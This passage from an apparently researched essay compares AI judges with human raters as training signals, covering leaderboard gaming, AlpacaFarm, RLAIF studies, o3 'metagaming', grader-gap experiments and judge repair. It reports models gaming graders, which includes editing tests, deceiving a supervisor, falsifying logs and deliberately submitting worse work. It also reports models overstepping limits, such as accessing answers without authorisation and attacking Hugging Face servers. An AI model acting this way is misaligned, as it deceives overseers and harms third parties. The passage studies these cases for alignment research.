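Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, ranks models by visitors' votes, which gives developers another reason to please people. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, the site names the two models being compared only after the vote, so a model's reputation cannot influence the result.

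In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, where it reached second place. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. When the site adjusted its scores for length and formatting, the model dropped to fifth. The version that Meta released to the public ranked 32nd.

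The gap between the two versions suggests that tuning for voters worked. The adjustment accounts for only three of the thirty places, so voters may also have responded to something it does not measure, such as a friendly tone. But The Decoder notes that score differences on the leaderboard are often marginal, so the ranks exaggerate the gap. Meta has not published how it tuned the experimental version, and it may have used a reward model or an AI judge in place of the voters.

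Developers can also benefit from the noise in human votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private versions that Meta tested on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good models receive scores with independent random errors, the highest score will be about two standard errors too high on average. A developer that publishes only that score benefits from noise that would have averaged out in training. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says the advantage disappears quickly as new votes arrive.

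Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, also tested how much training on Arena data helps a model. They fine-tuned three copies of a small model on mixtures with 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data. On 500 prompts from the site, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B. Their scores on a general knowledge test stayed between 64% and 67%, so the gain was specific to Arena-like prompts. But GPT-4o judged these comparisons, so the experiment shows that Arena data helps a model win when an AI judge stands in for the voters. Some of that gain may be real skill at answering the kind of question voters ask.

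Voters' standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* uses votes on fixed versions of models over many months and, according to its full title, finds that standards are rising. A model tuned to last year's voters may therefore please this year's voters less, while a fixed AI judge keeps the same standards until its developer replaces it.

### Human labels and GPT-4 labels in the same pipeline

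All these cases show that policies can exploit human approval, but none compares it with an AI judge under equal conditions. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) came closer. The Stanford team wanted a cheap simulation of human raters for testing training methods. They collected three sets of choices between pairs of answers to 10,000 instructions, one from 16 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, one from a single GPT-4 prompt, and one from a pool of 13 simulated annotators whose choices they reversed at random 25% of the time. They then fitted reward models to each set and trained policies based on Llama 7B.

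Each source's variability was measured by how often one verdict differed from the majority of three others from the same source. This happened 35% of the time for the crowd workers, 43% for the noisy pool and 10% for GPT-4. Yet GPT-4 matched the majority of three people about as often as another person did (65% versus 66%).

These figures allow a rough split between noise and bias. If all pairs are equally hard, as assumed earlier for the noise ceiling, a typical crowd worker picks the answer that people generally prefer about 74% of the time, and GPT-4 does so about 73% of the time. But GPT-4 departs from its own usual verdict only about 8% of the time, so most of its disagreements with that general preference would recur if it judged the same pairs again.

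The labels differed more clearly in training, where policies trained with the human labels or the noisy simulated ones won more comparisons as their reward-model scores rose, up to a point, and then won fewer. This is called over-optimisation, and it happens when a policy's score keeps rising after its answers have stopped improving. With the plain GPT-4 labels, the win rate kept rising.

A different evaluator scored each set of runs. Crowd workers scored the policies trained on human labels, the simulated pool scored those trained on its own labels, and GPT-4 scored those trained on GPT-4's labels. The results are therefore weaker evidence than they appear that the AI labels were harder to exploit.

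Dubois and colleagues favour the explanation that noise in the labels can turn into lasting errors in a reward model. On this account, GPT-4's more consistent labels produced a better-fitted reward model with fewer errors to exploit. Their results offer some support, because over-optimisation also seemed to appear when they added only random reversals to the simulated labels, although it was strongest when they used both the reversals and the 13 annotators.

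The other explanation is that the policy learned to exploit GPT-4's biases, which GPT-4's own scores would not reveal. If GPT-4 overrates long answers, for example, it will rate padded answers too highly both when it labels the training data and when it scores the result, so the win rate will keep rising. Crowd workers would likewise have kept approving of answers that exploited their own biases, so the falling win rate in their runs suggests that the policy was exploiting mistakes in the reward model.

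Both explanations can be true. To separate them, people would have to score the policies trained on GPT-4's labels at many points during training. Dubois and colleagues had people score one such policy, against answers from an older OpenAI model:

| Source of the labels | Win rate when people judge |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 50% |
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| Noisy simulated pool | 43% |

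People saw an improvement from GPT-4's labels, but a smaller one than from human labels. With 805 comparisons per model, the five-point difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so it is only just distinguishable from chance. The comparison covers a single point in training, so it does not show whether people's approval would later have fallen while GPT-4's kept rising.

The crowd workers' scores were also an imperfect measure of quality. The workers gave the policy trained on human labels a higher win rate than ChatGPT, which Dubois and colleagues call surprising for such a small model. They explain that they had limited ChatGPT to short answers and that both the crowd workers and the simulated annotators preferred longer ones. Choosing the best of 16 answers by reward-model score was enough to raise the average length from 278 characters to 570.

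### RLAIF against RLHF

Lee and colleagues had human evaluators compare the policy trained on AI labels with the one trained on human labels. Evaluators preferred the AI-trained policy 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, neither of which differs significantly from a tie. Adjusting for length lowered these figures to 47% and 50%. In a third task, evaluators rated single replies as harmless or harmful. They rated 88% of the AI-trained policy's replies harmless, compared with 76% for the human-trained policy and 64% for the starting model. A policy can score well on this measure by refusing requests, so the result does not show that the AI-trained policy's replies were better overall.

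These results make it unlikely that AI labels led to much more visible exploitation than human labels did. They are weaker evidence about exploitation that people miss, because there was no gold standard beyond the evaluators' own opinions. To choose which version of each policy to test, the researchers took four high-scoring versions from each run, had a language model compare their answers with the starting model's, and read about a dozen examples themselves. This selection may have screened out versions that had begun to exploit their reward model.

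Lee and colleagues also report how well each reward model predicted human choices held back from training. The models trained on human labels were right 79.3% of the time for summaries, 76.0% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness, compared with 74.2%, 67.8% and 69.7% for those trained on AI labels. The test measures something different for each kind of model, so these scores don't show that human raters were more predictable. A model trained on human labels is predicting the kind of rater it learned from. A model trained on AI labels learned to predict the AI labeller, so when people disagree with that labeller, predicting its verdict correctly counts as an error.

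On helpfulness, for example, the AI labeller agreed with people at most 69.1% of the time, whichever prompt the researchers used, and the reward model agreed with people 67.8% of the time. Two evaluators with these rates could agree with each other on anything from about 37% to 99% of the pairs, so the similar rates don't show how closely the reward model copied the labeller. To find out how predictable the labeller was, the researchers would have had to test the reward model on AI labels it had not been trained on.

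A reward model's accuracy on human labels was also a poor guide to which policy people would prefer after reinforcement learning. For summaries, a reward model trained on labels from a simpler prompt was 77.9% accurate, while one trained on labels from a more detailed prompt with reasoning was 74.2% accurate. People preferred the policy trained with the less accurate reward model.

In another comparison, one policy trained on scores directly from a small AI judge, and another trained on a reward model fitted to labels from an AI model of the same size. People preferred the first policy's summaries 60% of the time. Over this amount of training, the policy benefited from direct access to the judge, although that access could have exposed more of the judge's flaws.

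Direct comparisons of this kind remain rare. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, says RLAIF can match RLHF on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue, which are still the tasks that Lee and colleagues tested. Both head-to-head studies used small policies and AI labellers from 2023, so their results may not apply to current judges or to long tasks that people struggle to check.

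### Human ratings that come from a model

Some crowd workers use language models to produce their ratings. This is hard to detect when workers choose between two answers, because they submit only a click and no text that might reveal that they used a model.

Even a minority of such ratings can change what a reward model learns. In the earlier example, people preferred a padded answer 55% of the time and an AI judge preferred it 95% of the time. If a quarter of the "human" labels come from that judge, the combined preference is

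$$0.75 \times 0.55 + 0.25 \times 0.95 = 0.65$$

The reward model's bonus for padding then rises from 0.20 to $\ln(0.65/0.35)$, or about 0.62. A policy trained on these labels would be exploiting an AI bias, although its developer would describe the training as RLHF. The ratings would also look more consistent than ratings people produce themselves. Both effects shrink the measured difference between human and AI evaluators.

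The two head-to-head studies differ in the risk that their human raters used AI. Lee and colleagues took their human training labels from datasets published in 2020 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed, although they recruited their final evaluators later. Dubois and colleagues hired crowd workers in 2023, but those workers agreed with one another much less than GPT-4 agreed with itself, which suggests that most of them were not copying verdicts from the same model.

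### An experiment that compares like with like

A fair comparison would start with one policy and one set of answer pairs. People and a current AI judge would label the pairs with the same instructions and information, including any passage the question depends on. The people would be supervised and have no access to a language model. A third set of labels would be the AI judge's choices with enough of them reversed at random to match the inconsistency of the human labels, as in AlpacaFarm. This would help separate the effect of noise from the effect of bias.

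The researchers would fit the same kind of reward model to each set and test each one on unused labels from both people and the judge. A model's accuracy on labels from its own source, adjusted for that source's noise ceiling, would measure how predictable that source is. They would then train a policy against each reward model for the same number of steps, well past the point where a developer would normally stop, and save copies along the way.

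New raters, the AI judge and a gold standard would all score every copy. The gold standard could be known answers or the judgments of experts with as much time as they needed. Exploitability would be the part of a policy's score increase from its own kind of evaluator that did not also appear in the gold-standard scores. Dubois and colleagues paid people $242 to evaluate one model. At that rate, evaluating twenty copies of each of the three policies would cost about $15,000, though experts would cost much more.

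If the policy trained on the unaltered AI labels kept gaining approval from the AI judge while its gold-standard score fell, it would have exploited the judge's biases undetected. If that policy's gold-standard score held steady but the scores of the policies trained on human labels and on the reversed AI labels both fell, noise would be the more likely cause. A fourth policy, scored directly by the AI judge during training, would show how much difference unlimited access to the judge makes. People could not score every answer in a matching run, so this policy would have no human-scored equivalent.

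## What frontier models' reasoning shows about how they picture their graders

The training experiments with AI judges rarely showed whether a policy was acting out of habit or aiming for a verdict it expected. Frontier models offer another kind of evidence because they write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of it is about how the answer will be scored. A model that reasons about its grader is trying to predict a verdict, so this evidence bears on how predictable graders are. But the main studies do not measure how often such predictions are right, and most do not distinguish between graders that are programs, AI judges or people.

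### Metagaming in o3's training

The term metagaming comes from tabletop games, where it means choosing a character's actions using knowledge that only the player has. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI use it for a model's reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario it was given, whether or not the model guesses correctly.

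The study examined o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, during a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its capabilities and came before any safety training. It tested copies of the model saved at different points (checkpoints) and used a monitor to flag metagaming in the written reasoning. Some tests were hard engineering tasks, while others tested alignment by giving the model a reason to lie, cheat or hide its abilities.

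Metagaming became more common on both the alignment tests and the engineering tasks as training went on. A narrower behaviour, the model remarking that it is probably taking an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% on the alignment tests and stayed at zero on the engineering tasks. The training did not include the alignment tests, so the model had not learned to recognise them from practice.

On a test that tempted the model to falsify logs, metagaming kept increasing while the length of the reasoning barely changed, so longer reasoning does not explain the rise. Later checkpoints were also not significantly better at telling tests from real use when asked directly. The model seems to have become more inclined to think about evaluation without getting better at detecting it.

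The incentives in the prompt mattered too. In one test, Schoen and Nitishinskaya told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its release, and its reasoning about the evaluation increased over training. When they reversed the rule, so that scoring below the threshold would block release, this reasoning did not increase.

The published transcripts give some idea of the graders the model pictured. On an impossible coding task, it considered whether "hidden tests" would run after it submitted its work, which suggests that it pictured a program. On another test, it suspected that a "hidden evaluation" would compare two sets of its answers. That grader could be a program, an AI judge or a person. The clearest guess about an AI judge is from the test with the logs, where the model wrote "maybe the dataset's scoring uses LLM to evaluate believability".

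In the same transcript, however, the model also considered a classifier that works on numerical representations of text, and a check for certain keywords. These graders would reward different things. A language model might accept a convincing story, while a keyword check would respond only to particular words. The model was listing possible graders, not predicting what one of them would decide. At other times it used vague terms such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", and the overall metagaming rates combine all of these cases.

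### What changed after safety training

Safety training had very different effects on different tests. The table compares a late checkpoint from the capability training with the o3 model that OpenAI released.

| Alignment test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released model |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Hiding abilities | 23.5% | 54.5% |

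On the test with the logs, misaligned actions also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya do not treat this as clear evidence that the model had stopped thinking about its grader. It may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons or to leave the metagaming out of its written reasoning, and they were still looking for a way to tell which. On the test of hiding abilities, misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, and metagaming also rose.

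A model could also pass safety training by coming to believe that graders reward honest logs. It would then write honest logs, but the lower rate of falsification would be weak evidence of what it would do with a different grader. Training the model to stop writing about graders would make the problem harder to study, since the model might only get better at avoiding detection.

Written metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding tool, and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. The figures come from different models, so they are not comparable, and neither includes metagaming that a model does not write down.

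### The grader gap

The measure of reward-seeking introduced earlier depends on changing a model's beliefs about its grader. The simplest way to do that is to describe the grader's preferences in the prompt, which sometimes works. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for an odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. This method is unreliable with more suspicious models. Højmark and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 took a stated conflict between graders and users to be a test, and submitted the code that users were said to prefer.

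They therefore taught the beliefs by fine-tuning on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and training manuals. The documents described what graders and other parties preferred but never showed a model acting on those preferences, so the model could not just copy the behaviour.

Teaching a model only the grader's preference would leave the result ambiguous. If the model learns that graders like a certain style and starts using it, it may have inferred that users like it too. Each set of documents therefore gave the grader and another party opposite preferences, and a second copy of the model learned the reverse. The grader gap is

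$$\text{gap} = R_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R_f$ is how often the model's output has feature $f$. In the first term, the grader $G$ prefers the feature and the other party $D$ prefers its opposite. In the second term, these preferences are swapped. Suppose the feature is double quotation marks in code. A model that uses them 70% of the time out of habit, regardless of the documents, has a gap of zero. If another model uses them 80% of the time when it believes the grader likes them and 30% when it believes the grader dislikes them, its gap is 50 percentage points. A negative gap means the model follows the other party's preferences.

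To compare results across tasks, Højmark and colleagues convert each rate $R$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, before subtracting. This avoids understating changes near 0% or 100%, where a rate has little room to move. On this scale, going from 50% to 73% counts about the same as going from 90% to 96%.

They applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capability training, using three features of coding style and 14 coding tests. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. The gap in the grader's favour grew during training in all three comparisons. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the gap between them changed much less, so the model had not just become more responsive to authority in general. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on two of the other main tests, and all the checkpoints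 came from a single training run.

Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain tool, but it could not finish the task without it. When the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, a late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. With the preferences reversed, it did so only 9% of the time. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 over the training run. The late checkpoint also had a much larger gap than the early one on a test of falsifying reports.

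Fine-tuning could have changed more than the intended beliefs, so the researchers tested whether the method measures what it should by applying it to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. Both had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the tests. On the choice between two ways of building lists in Python, the average gap for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 points before the reward-hacking training to 86 points after it. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to reward-hack more strongly than Kimi K2.5.

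This result suggests the method detects something real about how a model treats its grader. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the reward hackers had apparently learned a broader tendency to please graders. A small gap is harder to interpret, because the model may not have recalled the documents during the task.

These experiments were mostly about automated code grading. The invented documents described the grader as an automatic process that scores code, and the reward hackers had trained against unit tests, short programs that check whether code works. In one transcript from the promise test, the model reasoned that the grader "runs unit tests". The users in the documents were people but did not score anything, so a preference for the grader over users does not show a preference for AI judges over human raters.

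The researchers also supplied the beliefs, so the gap measures whether the model acts on them, not how well it predicts a grader. This resembles the experiment in which a model exploited invented reward-model biases that it had only read about.

### Awareness without written reasoning

On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model acted on the grader's apparent preference without writing about the grader.

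Anthropic has looked for such unwritten awareness in its models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. It had already examined training transcripts this way for Claude Mythos Preview, according to that model's system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model tends to reason about how its outputs will be graded, though this appears to affect its behaviour only modestly. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in the activations in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

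Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, reports that grader awareness increased during training and was lower in deployment. Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the card puts hidden awareness at about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of grader hacking, with 6% actively exploitative. The 24% comes only from those high-risk environments, so it does not show a fivefold rise since Opus 4.8.

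Anthropic also used steering to test whether this awareness affects behaviour. Steering here means altering a model's activations as it runs to weaken a particular representation. Højmark and colleagues report that steering against Fable 5's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation was helping the model score well.

Anthropic found that steering also affected how Mythos 5 communicated in coding environments. Unit tests don't check how a model explains its work, so this could be a sign that the model had learned to write for a grader that reads prose, such as an AI judge or a reward model. But a model that thinks less about grading might also communicate differently because it pays more attention to the user.

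In other cases, models seem to have pictured different kinds of grader. Mythos Preview once gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The word "anyone" suggests a person, but it could be just a turn of phrase. In one task graded by a program, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

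### Ordinary test-taking or confused text

Much of this reasoning could be ordinary test-taking. Students can legitimately work out how many marks a question carries, and anyone who reads an ambiguous question will wonder what its author wanted. A model can only guess whether the author meant scoring to be part of the scenario. In one of the published transcripts, o3 is asked whether a text is "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". To answer, a model would probably have to think about tests and the people who design them.

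Some of the transcripts are also barely readable. The late o3 checkpoint used "Redwood" for almost anything connected with AI safety or evaluation, and used it more often than "OpenAI". It also used "evaluation" and "training" interchangeably. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found it difficult to tell whether the model believed it was in training or in a test.

Even when a model's reasoning is readable, it may justify the model's answer rather than cause it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught a small model a set of rules, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Before 92% of its harmful answers, the model argued that its rules did not apply. A version that had not been taught the rules did so before only 34%. Both versions ended up giving harmful answers at about the same rate, so the arguments were a poor guide to why the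 model complied.

Schoen has agreed, in reply to such criticism, that the concept of metagaming is loose and needs improving. Schoen explained that the confusing transcript was included to show how tangled the reasoning can become, and that other cases are clearer, such as when a model decides not to cheat on a task because a monitor might catch it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had also written that metagaming is not harmful in itself and they saw no sign of the model adopting a malicious persona. Schoen points to the grader gap for more rigorous evidence that models adapt to what they believe graders want.

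The grader gap is good evidence that the reasoning about graders is more than confused text, because changing the model's beliefs about them would not change its behaviour so consistently if the reasoning were only noise. It is weaker evidence that the model is doing more than ordinary test-taking, since a conscientious student would also switch to the examiner's favourite style. The broken promises are harder to explain as ordinary test-taking, because the model had learned that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty and it deceived the supervisor anyway.

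### What remains unproven about AI judges

Højmark and colleagues use "grader" for a reward model in training, an evaluation grader in testing or a monitor in deployment. This definition suits the study of reward-seeking in general, but a reward model may have learned from human choices, so a model that aims to please its grader could indirectly be aiming at human approval. Most of the measurements also come from coding, where tests do much of the scoring.

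A model that acts on its beliefs about a code grader may well do the same with an AI judge, but its beliefs about the judge may be less accurate. Unit tests have definite pass conditions, and a model can sometimes find them in its working environment. An AI judge may apply a long rubric that the model never receives, so the model would have to infer the judge's preferences from scores or from general knowledge of language models. The judge could therefore be harder to predict than a program but still easier than a group of human raters, though none of these studies compares all three.

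Researchers could adapt the contrastive method to compare the influence of beliefs about AI judges and human raters. They would train one copy of a model on documents in which AI judges prefer short answers and human raters prefer long ones, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. In both sets, AI judges would score one type of task and people would score another. If answers followed the AI judges' supposed preference on the first type more closely than the human raters' on the second, beliefs about AI judges would have the stronger influence. Researchers would need to swap which grader scores which type of task in half the runs, in case one type leaves more room to vary the length.

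That would still not show whether the model's own beliefs are accurate. The missing forecasting test, in which one model predicts both AI and human verdicts, could show this if researchers repeated it with an unaltered model at several points during training. If the model's predictions improved faster for AI judges than for human raters, training would be making the AI judges the more predictable evaluators.

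## Whether AI judges are easier to audit and repair

The strongest argument for AI judges is that developers can test them extensively and repair the flaws they find. This holds even if policies can predict AI judges more easily than they can predict human raters. Before training starts, a developer can run the judge on thousands of cases, edit an answer and run it again, examine the judge's internal workings, and retrain it. Nobody can do most of this with a workforce of human raters. The argument concerns exploitability rather than predictability, since a repaired judge may be as easy to predict as before.

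### Testing a judge on edited answers

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 18 judges for 12 kinds of bias. They started with pairs of answers in which people had marked one as better, then made changes that might tempt a judge towards the worse one, such as giving it a citation or a more confident tone. Their measure is

$$\text{overturn rate} = \frac{\text{correct verdicts that turn wrong after the edit}}{\text{verdicts that were correct before the edit}}$$

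The full test has 4,504 pairs, so a judge gives about 9,000 verdicts. A person who judged one pair a minute would need 150 hours, and would probably remember the original pair when judging the edited one. Researchers can show the two versions to different people, but then differences between the people get mixed up with the effect of the edit.

The overturn rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus 7B, a model fine-tuned for judging. Accuracy poorly predicted the overturn rate. Two reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B were each right on about 83% of the original pairs, but the edits overturned 11.4% of one model's correct verdicts and 23.3% of the other's.

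These rates probably overstate the biases, because almost any change to a prompt can flip a close verdict. With Claude, 384 verdicts went from correct to wrong, but 291 went from wrong to correct.

A developer can include the policy in the audit too, by calculating exposure as Lyu and colleagues did. They needed a sample only about 5% as large as the number of answers a policy writes in one training run.

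### Reading a judge's activations

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) asked in *Opening LLM Judges* whether a judge that gives a wrong verdict lacks the information needed for the right one. Without changing the judge, they used probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict which of two answers humans had labeled as better. The main test was the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse answer is meant to look better.

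On average, the verdicts of 50 judges matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, worse than a coin toss. Probes trained on the same judges' activations matched the labels 84.6% of the time. Much of that gain could come from answer length, because always picking the shorter answer matches the labels 79.9% of the time on this benchmark. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still matched the labels 68.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

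The activations therefore contain information about quality that the verdict doesn't reflect, and a developer with some human labels may be able to use it without replacing the judge. Mukherjee and Sitaram tried this by training small policies on preference labels from different sources. In one comparison on LLMBar, a policy trained on a judge's verdicts picked the better answer in 46.3% of new pairs, compared with 78.7% for one trained on the probe's labels and 82.5% for one trained on human labels. That test had only 80 pairs. On a benchmark where the verdicts were already mostly right, the probe's labels added one to three points.

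Mukherjee and Sitaram also located some of the biases inside the judges. Switching off a few attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text, reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. They removed length bias in a similar way, but the judges then agreed with people no more often than before.

When judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, as they do in many recent training pipelines, the probes did no better than the judges' own scores. Probing also requires the judge's weights, which a developer doesn't have if it rents the judge from another company.

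### Retraining a judge

Zhou and colleagues also tried to repair judges. They had GPT-4o write extra wrong answers that had a tempting feature, such as a citation or a confident tone, and trained judges to keep choosing the better answer. The table compares this method with ordinary judge training.

| Judge | Training | Overturn rate | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
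| Qwen 2.5 7B, writes a verdict | Ordinary | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, writes a verdict | With bias examples | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reward model | Ordinary | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reward model | With bias examples | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | Ordinary | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | With bias examples | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% |

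The full repair more than halved the overturn rate of the judge that writes verdicts, which was 26.9% before any training. It also lowered accuracy on the original pairs by one to three points compared with ordinary training.

However, all three repaired judges did better on the edited pairs than on the originals, although the edits were meant to mislead them. In most of the training examples, the tempting feature appeared in the worse answer, so the judges may have learned to treat it as a sign of a bad answer. If so, the training partly reversed the biases instead of removing them. A policy could then score higher by cutting citations from answers that need them.

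In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) retrained an 8-billion-parameter judge on about 16,000 examples, some of which varied the order, length or formatting of the answers. Agreement with human labels rose from 69.6% to 76.8% on one test. Without the training stage aimed at biases, agreement still reached 75.7%, so most of the improvement came from the other stages.

A better judge is useful in training only if the model trained with it improves too. *BiasReducer* (2026) provides some evidence that it does. The paper's method edits a reward model directly instead of retraining it, and raised five reward models' average scores on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. Language models trained with the edited reward models were less wordy and less sycophantic.

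These were reward models of the kind used in RLHF, so a developer who relies on human labels can also repair the scorer. The advantage therefore applies to machine scorers in general more than to AI judges. The developer can't edit the human raters, however. Clearer instructions or test questions with known answers may reduce careless mistakes, but a bias that most raters share will still affect the labels.

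Every repair also depends on a person or model deciding which answer is better. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained their probes on human labels, so the probes could pick up the labellers' biases. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o check that the better answer in each training pair was still better, and a second model disagreed with about one in six of its decisions.

### Asking a rater to explain itself

A developer could also ask raters to explain their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how much such explanations reveal, using a method from psychology called choice blindness. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled it as their choice and asked them to justify it. The workers noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps.

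In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The worker had chosen an answer about the planet Venus, but the page displayed one that called Lucifer a planet. The worker praised the displayed answer as specific and accurate.

About 21% of the justifications drew on the swapped answer, so in those cases people were defending a verdict they had not given. Another 34.5% drew on the answer the person had chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to trace to either. The page showed only one answer, so people had to rely on memory to notice the swap, and some may have noticed without objecting.

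Wu then tested 15 AI judges on 200 pairs. After a judge had chosen an answer and given its reasons, Wu thanked it for choosing the other one. Nine judges accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. When Wu had the judges choose without giving reasons, four of the 15 became significantly easier to mislead. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges still rejected the false claim nearly every time.

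The judges were much more likely to switch answers under pressure. When Wu described their choice correctly but called the other answer much better and suggested reconsidering, the typical judge switched 91.4% of the time.

These results don't show that AI judges know their own reasons better than people do, because the judges still had both answers and their own verdict in front of them. The people had neither, and nobody put pressure on them.

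Explanations from human raters and AI judges are both weak evidence of what caused a verdict. People can sincerely defend a choice they never made. An AI judge's explanation may match its verdict only because the judge can reread the verdict, and a leading question may change the verdict instead of revealing the reason for it. But a developer can test an AI judge's explanation. If the judge says it based its choice on an answer's citations, the developer can delete them and run the judge again with no memory of the first run. This test is much harder with human raters because they can't forget the first version.

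### What audits and repairs miss

An audit mostly finds the flaws that someone thought to test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) partly avoids this limit by proposing its own explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers. It discards explanations that fail when the answers are edited, which left six suspected biases to train against. Like Wedgwood and colleagues' search for unlisted preferences, it can find only biases that appear in the answers it examines, and a policy may later write quite different answers.

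Even a thorough test with edited answers can give false reassurance. In a test on 1,000 prompts in *Alignment Tampering* (2026), four public reward models gave lower average scores to answers containing a certain keyword. But the study's policy wrote better answers when it included the keyword, and all four reward models scored those answers higher on average. Selecting the best-scoring answers would therefore spread the keyword, even though the reward models did not favor the keyword itself.

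A plain accuracy test can miss damage too. Wu swapped 10% of the human preference labels at random and trained a small reward model on the result. Its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but it reversed its preference on 11% of the pairs.

Known biases have also persisted despite earlier attempts to fix them. *One Bias After Another* found that five strong reward models still had problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. A simple correction to the models' internals reduced some biases but not others.

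After a repair, the policy still trains against a fixed judge and can learn to exploit another flaw. Lyu and colleagues simulated a repair by blocking one kind of empty answer in four training runs where a policy had exploited its judge. In all four, the policy exploited another kind instead. A developer could have used their exposure calculation to predict the replacement in three of the four runs. But exposure predicts only which flaw a policy exploits first. In several other runs, the policy later switched to an empty answer that the judge accepted more often.

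Developers can respond by repeating the repair. *ARES* (2026) searches for cases where a policy and its reward model go wrong, retrains the reward model on them, and then trains the policy against the repaired version. An AI judge labels unsafe outputs during the search, and three people agreed with 96% of its "unsafe" labels in a sample. Repeated repairs could keep a policy from exploiting its judge only if each search finds new flaws before the policy does.

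Such searches are easier with an AI judge because it is consistent, so a flaw that appears once in testing will usually appear again. Consistency also makes a missed flaw more harmful, since the judge will reward every output that exploits it.

### Combining judges

If one judge misses an error, another may catch it. In a second 2026 paper called *Judging the Judges*, unrelated to the study of padded answers with the same title, researchers tested this idea by training a small Qwen model with rubric rewards from one or two judges. They then evaluated the model on medical questions from HealthBench.

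Plain averaging didn't help. The model scored 0.296 after training with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone, 0.338 with DeepSeek-V3.1 alone and 0.307 with their average. The researchers then made two changes. They gave more weight to confident judges, using

$$c_j = \frac{1}{1 + \text{Var}_j}$$

where $\text{Var}_j$ is the variance of the probabilities that judge $j$ assigns to the ratings from 1 to 5. Suppose one judge is certain that an answer deserves 4, while another is evenly split between 1 and 5. The second judge's average rating is 3 and its variance is 4, so it gets a weight of 0.2 against the first judge's 1. The combined rating is

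$$\frac{1 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 3}{1.2} \approx 3.8$$

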